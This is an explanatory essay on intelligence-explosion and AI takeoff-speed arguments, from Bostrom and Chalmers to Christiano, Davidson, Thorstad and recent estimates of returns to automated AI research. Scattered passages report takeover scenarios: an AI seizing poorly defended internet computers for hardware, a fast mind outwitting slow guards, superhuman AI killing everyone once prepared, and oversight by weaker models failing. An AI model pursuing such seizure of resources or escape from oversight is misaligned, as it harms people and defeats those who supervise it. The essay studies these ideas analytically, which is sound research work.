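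Another of his reasons was that an AI could gain hardware suddenly, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Evolution had also turned ape-like ancestors into humans without an enormous increase in brain size, which suggested to him that gains in intelligence didn't become steeply harder. And he thought steady growth over years was unlikely because it would require a finely balanced law of diminishing returns. If each improvement led to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process would fizzle out, and if it led to more, the process would grow explosively.

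The last argument doesn't establish how long an explosion would take. A process that blows up can still take decades if each round is long, as Solomonoff's equations show for small budgets. The arguments about evolution and the fixed brain don't establish a duration either. Extra hardware is the only item on the list that could plausibly arrive within hours, but an AI can take over a given stock of computers only once.

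Hanson began by describing an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it is productive enough to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had any chance. He then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in the early 1960s that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team went on to develop the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and in 1968 it demonstrated them to a thousand computer professionals. This was as good a start as UberTool could hope for. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't seem to have made his team much more productive, even at improving tools.

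Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. So he expected gains to spread. Companies buy parts from each other, copy leaked ideas and share technical standards, which keeps any one of them from getting far ahead. He pointed out that farming and industry had benefited many competitors, whereas one early form of life seems to have eliminated all its rivals. He attributed this difference mainly to information having become much harder to keep secret.

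Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list of what affects how equal competitors are. But he added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He used both recursivity and the advantage that earlier wins give in winning again to explain why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

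The two men disagreed less about speed than the labels suggest. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing power, which had doubled about every two years for half a century. Consumption per person had taken about 35 years to double, and scientific progress about 15. By 2008 he was suggesting that with machine workers, the entire world economy might double in anything from a week to a month. At a month per doubling, a million-fold increase would still take about 20 months, and the growth would happen in many places at once.

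Engelbart's work is good evidence against the claim that useful feedback between tools leads to an explosion. It is weaker evidence about AI that does the research itself, because the human brain was still the slowest part of his feedback loop. Hanson's point about thousands of small insights applies to both cases, unless one AI can produce all those insights on its own.

### Chalmers on the premises

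The philosopher David Chalmers tried to turn Good's few lines into an argument that people could examine step by step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes AI of human level from AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long.
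2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each holds only "absent defeaters", that is, unless a disaster, deliberate restraint or something else stops the process. A critic writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, heard Chalmers give an early version as a talk and complained that he refused to define the three grades of AI. The published paper defines them, but its definitions assume a single scale of intelligence on which both people and mice can be placed.

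To support the third premise, Chalmers explains how Good's better machine leads to a whole series. If people design a machine more intelligent than they are, it will also be better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. Since the first machine is itself one that people designed, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

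This shows that the series can continue, but the gains might shrink. If the first machine improves on its maker by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, every machine is better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers saw that he needed a stronger premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regarded diminishing returns as a serious possibility, and the thesis as the part of the argument that most needed support.

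Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from what he called a speed explosion, in which faster computers speed up the design of still faster ones. Either could happen without the other. Machines could become ever more intelligent while each took ten years to build, or become ever faster without becoming more intelligent than a person. His use of "singularity" requires only the growth in intelligence.

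He was cautious about dates and suggested reading "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He thought years would be reasonable for the later steps, and noted that some people would say days or less. His argument does not favor those shorter times, because a reader can accept all three premises and still expect the process to last a lifetime.

### Bostrom's formula and three speeds

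In July 2014, five months before Hawking spoke to the BBC, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Its fourth chapter asks how long a machine would take to get from human-level intelligence to radical superintelligence, and begins from a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of well-directed design effort put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how little the system improves for a given amount of that effort. Bostrom gives no unit for either, or for intelligence, so the formula is nearly true by definition, though it is still useful for sorting the possible cases.

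Suppose the AI does most of the design work, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If resistance stays the same, the rate of improvement is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If resistance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is linear. If it rises as I², the machine improves more and more slowly. If resistance falls as I rises, halving whenever I doubles, the rate is proportional to I² and intelligence becomes infinite by a fixed date, as it does in Solomonoff's model.

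Bostrom divides takeoffs into three classes by duration, and cares about them mainly because of what people could do in the time.

| Takeoff | How long it lasts | What people have time to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Hold political debates, train experts, test policies and replace those that fail |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with institutions and tools that already exist, but hardly develop new ones |
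| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they prepared in advance |

The shortest takeoffs in Bostrom's fastest class last minutes, and he does not argue for anything shorter. Even a one-minute takeoff would last 120 times as long as half a second.

He thought a slow takeoff was less likely than the other two but did not rule it out. He expected the effort put into a promising system to grow as it approached human level, because it would attract more money and talent. He expected a larger change at what he called the crossover, the point after which the system itself contributes most of the effort to improve it. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises the argument that from then on, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one.

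Bostrom listed ways in which the resistance to progress might suddenly fall. A project might be missing only one crucial idea. The first human-level program might need far less hardware than was available, so its owners could run it faster or make many copies. Once the program could read well, it could also absorb whole libraries. Bostrom also took up Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. A machine that had taken years to reach the idiot's level might pass Einstein very soon afterwards. The takeoff would then look sudden to people even if the machine had been improving at a steady pace.

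Most of these are one-time gains. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used up the spare hardware and reading material before AI reached human level, and that continued hardware growth helps every kind of software. If so, the case for a fast takeoff depends mostly on the increase in design effort. The objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out a moderate takeoff, because a rapid rise in effort can still exceed a slow rise in difficulty. Bostrom's chapter doesn't measure how the difficulty changes, and without that measurement the formula can't show whether a takeoff would take minutes or decades.

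### A mind that runs a million times faster

The best argument that an intelligence explosion could happen extremely quickly is based on the speed of thought. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked up by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do, and later writers, including Yudkowsky, popularized the same factor. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. In half a second, it would do 500,000 seconds of thinking, or nearly six days' worth.

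In six days, a good programmer can find a fault in a program, rewrite part of it and check the result on paper. If a round of self-improvement required only thought, it could happen in a fraction of a second.

The factor of a million comes from comparing brains with chips. A nerve cell rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip goes through billions of cycles. But one chip cycle doesn't move a whole mind forward by one step, because the brain's tens of billions of cells all work at the same time and a computer needs a great many separate operations to imitate them. To run at a million times human speed, a machine must perform in half a second all the computation that a brain does in six days. A million copies running at human speed would do the same total amount of thinking in that half second, but each would have only half a second to think, which is too little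 for the many problems that require one idea to follow from another.

Distance also limits speed. Nerve cells exchange signals over thousandths of a second. A mind running a million times faster would have to exchange them in billionths of a second, and light travels only about 30 centimetres in one billionth. If its chips filled a building, the mind would spend much of its time waiting for signals, unless its designers arranged it so that distant parts rarely had to communicate.

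The argument also assumes that the machine can do without experiments, or can run them a million times faster too. A one-day laboratory test would feel like about 2,700 years to such a mind, and a three-month training run like 250,000. Suppose a project takes 100 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for results. Speeding up the thinking a million times reduces it to under nine seconds, but the waiting still takes 10 days, so the project goes only 11 times faster. Some work involves little waiting, such as proving theorems or simplifying code. Faster hardware could also shorten tests that run entirely on computers, although the tests would use chips that the machine needs for thinking.

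Speed may not bring the right kind of intelligence either. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weakly superhuman", and wondered whether a sped-up dog's mind would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. A fast human-level AI has better prospects than the dog, because people have already shown that human-level thinking can improve AI. But it would still have to come up with ideas that would take human researchers many years and many experiments to reach.

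Even if all these assumptions hold, the argument describes a late stage of the process, because somebody has to build the million-fold mind first.

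## Reasons given for a slower takeoff, 2017 to 2025

Most of the critics who wrote between 2017 and 2025 questioned whether a machine only slightly better than its designers would set off a runaway process. They had little to say about the later stage, when minds might run a million times faster than a person's. Two of these critics, Paul Christiano and Tom Davidson, still expected AI to transform the world within years of approaching human ability, so a "slow" takeoff in this debate often means only one that is slower than Yudkowsky expected.

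### Chollet on brains and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, published *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked.

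In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet argues that intelligence is always specific to a body, an upbringing and a set of problems. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would last more than a few days, and says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. So he thinks nobody could make an AI arbitrarily more intelligent just by tuning its brain, because its senses and environment would have to develop too.

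Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats chance when you average over every possible problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and thought it a bad sign that anyone would use it to argue about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky showed why with an old rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability that the next toss is heads at

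(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

A rule that estimates the chance of heads from past tosses gives about 67% after 150 heads and 75 tails. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, neither this rule nor any other would do better than guessing. But if the coin is biased, the rule's estimate soon gets close to the true chance of heads. A person can also spot repeating patterns that the rule misses, such as heads-tails-tails, and so can predict more kinds of sequence. The real world is full of regularities, so one method can be more general than another even if none suits every conceivable world.

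This answers the argument from the theorem, but a mind still has to learn from something outside itself. Yudkowsky grants that an AI would need some experience, but says this doesn't tell us whether it would need three days of it or three decades. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human players in three days. But Go is an unusually easy case, because the rules are short and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for anything in the outside world. AI research is only partly like that. A computer can check a short program almost at once, but it has to carry out a training run to see how well a new training method works.

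Chollet also objects that self-improvement is already common and doesn't explode. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and scientists use old discoveries to make new ones. Yet he thinks physics advanced about as much from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. He expects bottlenecks, diminishing returns and opposing forces to hold back any such process, so that it improves linearly or levels off.

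Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, which he blamed on bureaucracy. He disputed the claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, citing the world economy as a counterexample. Neither man offered a unit for measuring progress in physics, and without one it is hard to say whether that progress is linear.

They also disagreed about whether human brains limit the pace of AI research. Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a fast takeoff, imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but run their experiments on much the same computers. Because experiments take time, he guessed that progress might speed up only 50 times, so a year's progress would still take about a week.

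Chollet meant to rule out an explosion of any length. He expected people and machines to develop superhuman AI together over centuries, at a roughly constant pace. His examples don't establish that, because slow-thinking humans are part of every loop he describes. His case against a takeoff lasting seconds is stronger, since an AI that must learn from its surroundings can't learn faster than they respond.

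### Christiano and the doubling of world output

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that AI would eventually speed up its own progress enormously, but that people would see it coming. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should therefore come before one that is very good at it, and even the mediocre one would be valuable enough to change the economy.

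He proposed a test, quoted by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling should also come before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is a little under 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year and a one-year doubling needs 100%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any economic growth the world has seen. It could also be over within several years, a speed Bostrom would have called moderate.

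In an online discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) tried to identify where they disagreed. Christiano reasoned that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. If human researchers double the capability of AI in a year, the machine's doubling time at that point should also be about a year. He asked why anyone would expect it to overtake them only when it could double in ten seconds.

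Yudkowsky replied that a small change in a design can hugely change the results. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases others that may split more. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 further neutrons, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. After 10,000 steps, the first reaction is down to about a twenty-thousandth of its starting size, while the second is about 22,000 times larger. Yudkowsky therefore thought that the mediocre self-improver might come only a month, or possibly an hour, before the great one. But a reaction that gains 0.1% at each step needs almost 700 steps to double. Those steps are extremely short in a reactor, and the example does not show that they would be short for an AI.

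Yudkowsky also pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky said this missed the point, because the human case proves that designs exist in which a small addition brings a great deal of new ability. The human case does prove this, but it doesn't show that engineers who constantly test their systems and sell the intermediate ones would find such a design without warning.

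Yudkowsky also did not expect any economic warning. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep growth near 5% a year until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds". The three seconds refer to how long an already superhuman AI would take to kill people once it had finished preparing, not how long it would take to become superhuman.

His doubt about the economic test is reasonable even for someone who expects gradual progress. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI might have little effect on total output until just before it becomes transformative. Suppose AI produces a ten-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Output never jumps, but when the first one-year doubling begins, a little over three years later, it has risen by only about 23%, so the takeoff fails Christiano's test.

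Christiano said he would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, while the systems kept improving, and then started. The accumulated ability would then take effect all at once. His forecast of gradual change therefore depends on developers using each improvement as soon as they have it.

His argument makes it unlikely that AI would go from human level to far beyond it in seconds or even weeks, but it is not an argument against an explosion. He once imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, as in Yudkowsky's four-year series, the whole process would fit into one year.

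### Davidson's model of the last stretch

Davidson (2023) tried to quantify a gradual takeoff in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, written for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. He measured the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that could do all of them as well as a human professional.

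The model's basic quantity is effective compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm reaches the same ability with half the arithmetic, effective compute has doubled. The model then works like this:

1. Someone chooses how much effective compute AGI requires. Davidson's median is 10³⁶ operations, if developers had only the algorithms of 2020.
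2. They choose how much less would be enough for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times less, and the model fills in the stages between.
3. Effective compute rises as companies spend more on training, chips improve and researchers find better algorithms. Research spending drives the improvements in chips and algorithms.
4. AI takes over a growing share of the research, so effective compute rises faster.

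The length of the takeoff depends on how large the gap is and how fast developers cross it. If effective compute grew fivefold each year, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.7 years, and if it grew a hundredfold, crossing would take two. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year and thought a hundredfold was possible. He guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it would have automated 20% to 40% of the cognitive work in AI research, speeding up that research 1.3 to 1.8 times. In his simulations, automation shortens the takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

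His median was about three years, and he gave these chances on condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Length of takeoff | 20% to 100% of tasks in the economy | The same, if AGI needs only about 10³¹ operations | 20% to 100% of tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

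He therefore gave a takeoff of more than ten years about a 20% chance. The times in the last column are longer mainly because they are measured from an earlier point, as he expected companies to automate AI research before most other work. A lower compute requirement makes takeoff faster, partly because AI then arrives while companies can still expand training quickly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. He expected AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly everything to follow AGI within a year, unless people chose to go slower.

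Davidson warned that his probabilities were not robust, especially the 10% for under three months. The most doubtful input is the gap of 10,000, and he gave evidence that it could be too large or too small. Humans have about three times as many brain connections as chimpanzees. A model three times larger would need roughly ten times the training compute, and if that were the whole gap, a takeoff might last six to eighteen months at the speeds he considered likely. But this comparison puts intelligence on a single scale from chimpanzee to human, while AI may be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others for a long time. Davidson noted that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in farming, without coming close to doing the rest.

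Alexander had called this kind of takeoff slow, but he decided the name was wrong. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds* he compared it to Mount Everest, which has continuous slopes but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson also distinguished what AI can do from what people let it do. He expected companies to need about ten years to put AI to work in most of the economy, even if AI took only three years to become capable of the work.

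Davidson's model predicts an intelligence explosion that probably lasts years but might last months. Davidson gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, which would include one of seconds, but didn't break that figure down further.

### Thorstad on growth that has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually stops. For example, in a famous 1960 model, world population reached infinity by 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

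One reason growth stops is that people find the easy ideas first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the slow fish near the surface first, leaving the cleverer, deeper ones. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 this took 18 times the research effort it had in 1971. Thorstad cites this increase against Bostrom, who had suggested that hardware and software improved at such a pace with roughly constant effort. He argues that using AI researchers wouldn't remove the problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who does the research.

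The chip figures also offer some support for a faster takeoff. Over those 43 years, the transistor count doubled about 21 times, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. If machines did the research, they would keep up with the rising difficulty as long as each doubling let them do at least 14% more of it. If each doubling let them do twice as much, progress would accelerate sharply. Growth can therefore speed up even as ideas become harder to find, and several economists' growth models allow for this. Researchers have since tried to measure which effect is larger for AI software, the rising difficulty or the added research capacity.

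Thorstad answers that more computing power brings much less than a proportional gain in ability. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains.

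For chess and Go, this depends on the choice of scale, because Thompson and colleagues measured performance in Elo points, which are logarithmic. Weather and oil are better examples because their results don't rely on Elo. But none of the five tasks is AI research, and Thorstad's evidence doesn't show how much more useful research a machine does when its computing power doubles.

Thorstad's remaining reasons concern bottlenecks and physics. The parts of a program that nobody can speed up limit how fast the whole can run, and waiting for experiments would similarly hold back a very fast mind. Improving hardware also requires mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and packing more of them together makes chips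 harder to power and cool.

Defenders reply that software can improve while the hardware stays the same. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that competed with OpenAI's reasoning models although its training allegedly cost less than $6 million. If that figure is right, better methods can save a lot of compute, but we can't tell from one such saving how many more remain. Thorstad suspects some algorithms may already be close to the best possible.

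*Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It concedes that philosophers' criticisms have some force against the strong version, but finds the weak one much better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad leaves room for something like the weak version, saying that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know.

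Thorstad's points about factories and energy count heavily against any takeoff that relies on new hardware and lasts only seconds. His case is weaker against a software explosion that lasts months, especially one that stops after making AI moderately better than people. He says that none of his reasons makes an explosion physically impossible, but they put the burden of proof on those who predict one, and he thinks Chalmers and Bostrom failed to meet it.

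### The missing examples

El Louadi, who teaches at a management school in Tunis, raises a more direct objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025. He states that no AI architecture has ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He says that systems in experiments designed to produce it improved slightly for one or two cycles and then levelled off. He adds that people, not models, came up with every major architectural advance from 2023 to 2025.

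His charts are less convincing than this claim. One compares rising research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with shrinking gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The best models gained 16.1 percentage points in 2021 and 3.6 in 2025. But a model that already answers 90% correctly can't gain another 16 points.

The other chart shows AI progress as a smooth line with no sign of a takeoff. El Louadi calculated the line from the growth in training compute, using a known rule for how a model's errors fall as compute increases. Because the line comes from compute alone, it would look just as smooth if AI had begun to find better algorithms for itself.

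The central claim doesn't depend on the charts, and Wen and colleagues broadly agreed with it in their 2026 survey. El Louadi thinks sixty years without an example should make people more sceptical. It should to some extent, but for most of those years no computer could do any AI research, so it isn't surprising that none improved itself. In Yudkowsky's reactor analogy, every reaction dies out even just below the threshold, so past failures don't show how far away the threshold is. The record up to November 2025 therefore rules out an explosion that had already begun, but not a later one, however long it took.

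El Louadi also sees a growing consensus against "speculative notions" of machines vastly surpassing people. But in a 2023 AI Impacts survey reported by Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% of machine-learning researchers thought there was at least an even chance that AI doing most research would make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. That would be a fairly rapid explosion, although the same researchers may still reject one that takes only seconds.

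### Whether a slower takeoff would be safer

In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title predicts that building superhuman AI will kill everyone, with no condition about speed. El Louadi treats the book's argument as a chain that begins with an intelligence explosion and fails without one.

Yudkowsky had rejected that idea in the 2021 discussion with Christiano. He described a world in which AI persuades voters to open borders and allow more house-building, and output doubles over four years before anyone builds a more dangerous system. This would be slow by Christiano's test, but Yudkowsky said "so what", because everyone still dies. He also thought it made little difference whether the mediocre self-improver came an hour or a month before the great one, because people would waste the time. Governments had let ordinary procedures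 slow their response to Covid, and he expected that if one developer stopped after a warning, another would carry on.

Thorstad disagrees, arguing that if superhuman AI arrives slowly, rival projects have time to catch up and people have time to study the systems and react, so anyone predicting extinction has more to prove. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing for the Future of Life Institute, takes a position in between. She thinks AI smarter than people could threaten human survival even without rapid self-improvement, but that an intelligence explosion would make this more likely, because safety measures that work during a slow takeoff might fail in a sudden one. One such measure is to have weaker models supervise stronger ones, which is harder when the stronger model becomes far more capable before anyone has tested the supervisor.

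## Estimates of how much automated research would speed up AI, 2025 to 2026

In the chip figures that Thorstad cited, the number of transistors doubled roughly five times for each doubling of research effort. Chan and colleagues call this ratio the returns to research effort, or r. Chips don't do research, so a high r did not make them improve themselves. But if AI did all the research on AI software, r would largely determine whether progress sped up or slowed down. In the simplest model, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Researchers published several estimates of r for AI software in 2025 and 2026, and most of the central values lie between 1 and 2.

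### The growth equation

That model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software in this form, where ^ means "to the power of":

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is software quality. When it doubles, developers can get the same results with half the compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which software quality improves.
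- E is the amount of research labour, human or artificial.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or have to wait for each other.
- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, the percentage growth that a fixed number of researchers can achieve halves every time software quality doubles.

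Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Chan and colleagues ask what happens once AI does all of it while the stock of chips stays fixed. If better software halves the compute that each artificial researcher needs, a company can run twice as many of them, so E = k × A, where k is a constant. Putting this into the growth rate gives

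growth rate = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is another constant, k^λ. If λ is larger than β, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, so the next improvement of the same size comes sooner. This is the same as saying that r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, the systems keep improving but more and more slowly. An r that stayed above 1 would produce infinite growth by a fixed date, as in Solomonoff's equations, but Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches its physical limits.

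The step from E to k × A is exact only when better software makes AI cheaper to run. Some improvements make training more efficient instead, so the company gets a more capable model rather than more copies. For these improvements, Chan and colleagues assume that the model's value, measured in researchers, rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and nobody has good data on it.

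### A tenfold pace in seventeen months

For their worked example, Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI. Averaging across three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The growth rate varies as A^0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies it by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
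2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to double training efficiency.
4. Later doublings take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. The ninth takes about 16 days.
5. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about eight and a half doublings. Nine doublings take about 17 months in all.

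By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This clearly meets the paper's threshold for an intelligence explosion, if r stays the same and nothing else slows progress.

The value of λ, 1.40, looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe when extra researchers usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone. But the time the pace takes to rise tenfold also depends on the difference between them. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 lengthens that time from 17 months to about 23, which isn't enough to overturn the result.

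The example also leaves out the jump in the workforce when AI first replaces human researchers, which Chan and colleagues estimate separately. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs lasting up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

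Taken literally, the equation implies an absurdly fast takeoff after such a jump. If 2 million artificial researchers replace 2,000 people, research labour rises a thousandfold. With λ at 1.40, progress becomes about 16,000 times faster, so the first doubling takes 12 minutes instead of 4.5 months. With 200 million artificial researchers, it takes 1.2 seconds.

The standard equation can produce a takeoff of seconds, but only under conditions where it no longer describes research, and nobody offers this as a forecast. Economists have tested the equation on growth of a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how much research can happen at the same time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish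 and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much progress extra researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

### Measuring the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast software has improved and how fast the research behind it has grown. Ho and Whitfill measured research by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They combined the counts with existing estimates of how quickly algorithms in each field had cut the compute needed for a given result. Their central estimate of r for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71.

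Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, and the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because they were calculated as if the paper counts were accurate. The residual connection, an important design feature of language models, came from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses the work behind it. Including academic research might raise r, because universities have probably expanded their research more slowly than AI companies, and total effort would then have grown less for the same improvement in software. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant. They think reasoning models may have increased it.

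Chan and colleagues add a reason why estimates of r may be too high. The estimates come from years in which companies were rapidly buying more compute, and some software improvements help much only when compute is plentiful. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind. However, most estimates leave out progress in post-training and scaffolds, and including it would raise r. They also treat a brilliant researcher as equal to some number of mediocre ones. If that is wrong, gains in capability are worth more than these estimates imply.

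Estimates by other methods vary just as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how quickly software doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew, and got a range of 1 to 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used computer vision and got a central value of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess and got 0.83, with a range of about 0.53 to 1.12.

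The chess estimate draws on some of the best data available, because chess programs have Elo ratings going back many years and researchers can follow progress over time instead of relying on one average rate. Its central value is below 1, which is a reason not to treat values above 1 as settled. However, chess is only one field, and chess programs are very different from language models.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, measuring research by the company's spending on compute and its number of staff instead of by papers. Compute was growing at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input, the combined input grew at about 1.15, which gives an r of 0.96. Unlike the paper counts, this method includes the compute that researchers use but ignores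 everything OpenAI learned from people elsewhere.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration

Artificial researchers would need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. In their simplest correction for this, Ho and Whitfill assume that extra labour always helps, but helps less when compute stays fixed, so they multiply r by labour's share of research input. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share was 59%. A broader calculation gives 75%, so they use about two-thirds, which leaves one-third for labour. The correction lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and leaves all their other central estimates below 1 too.

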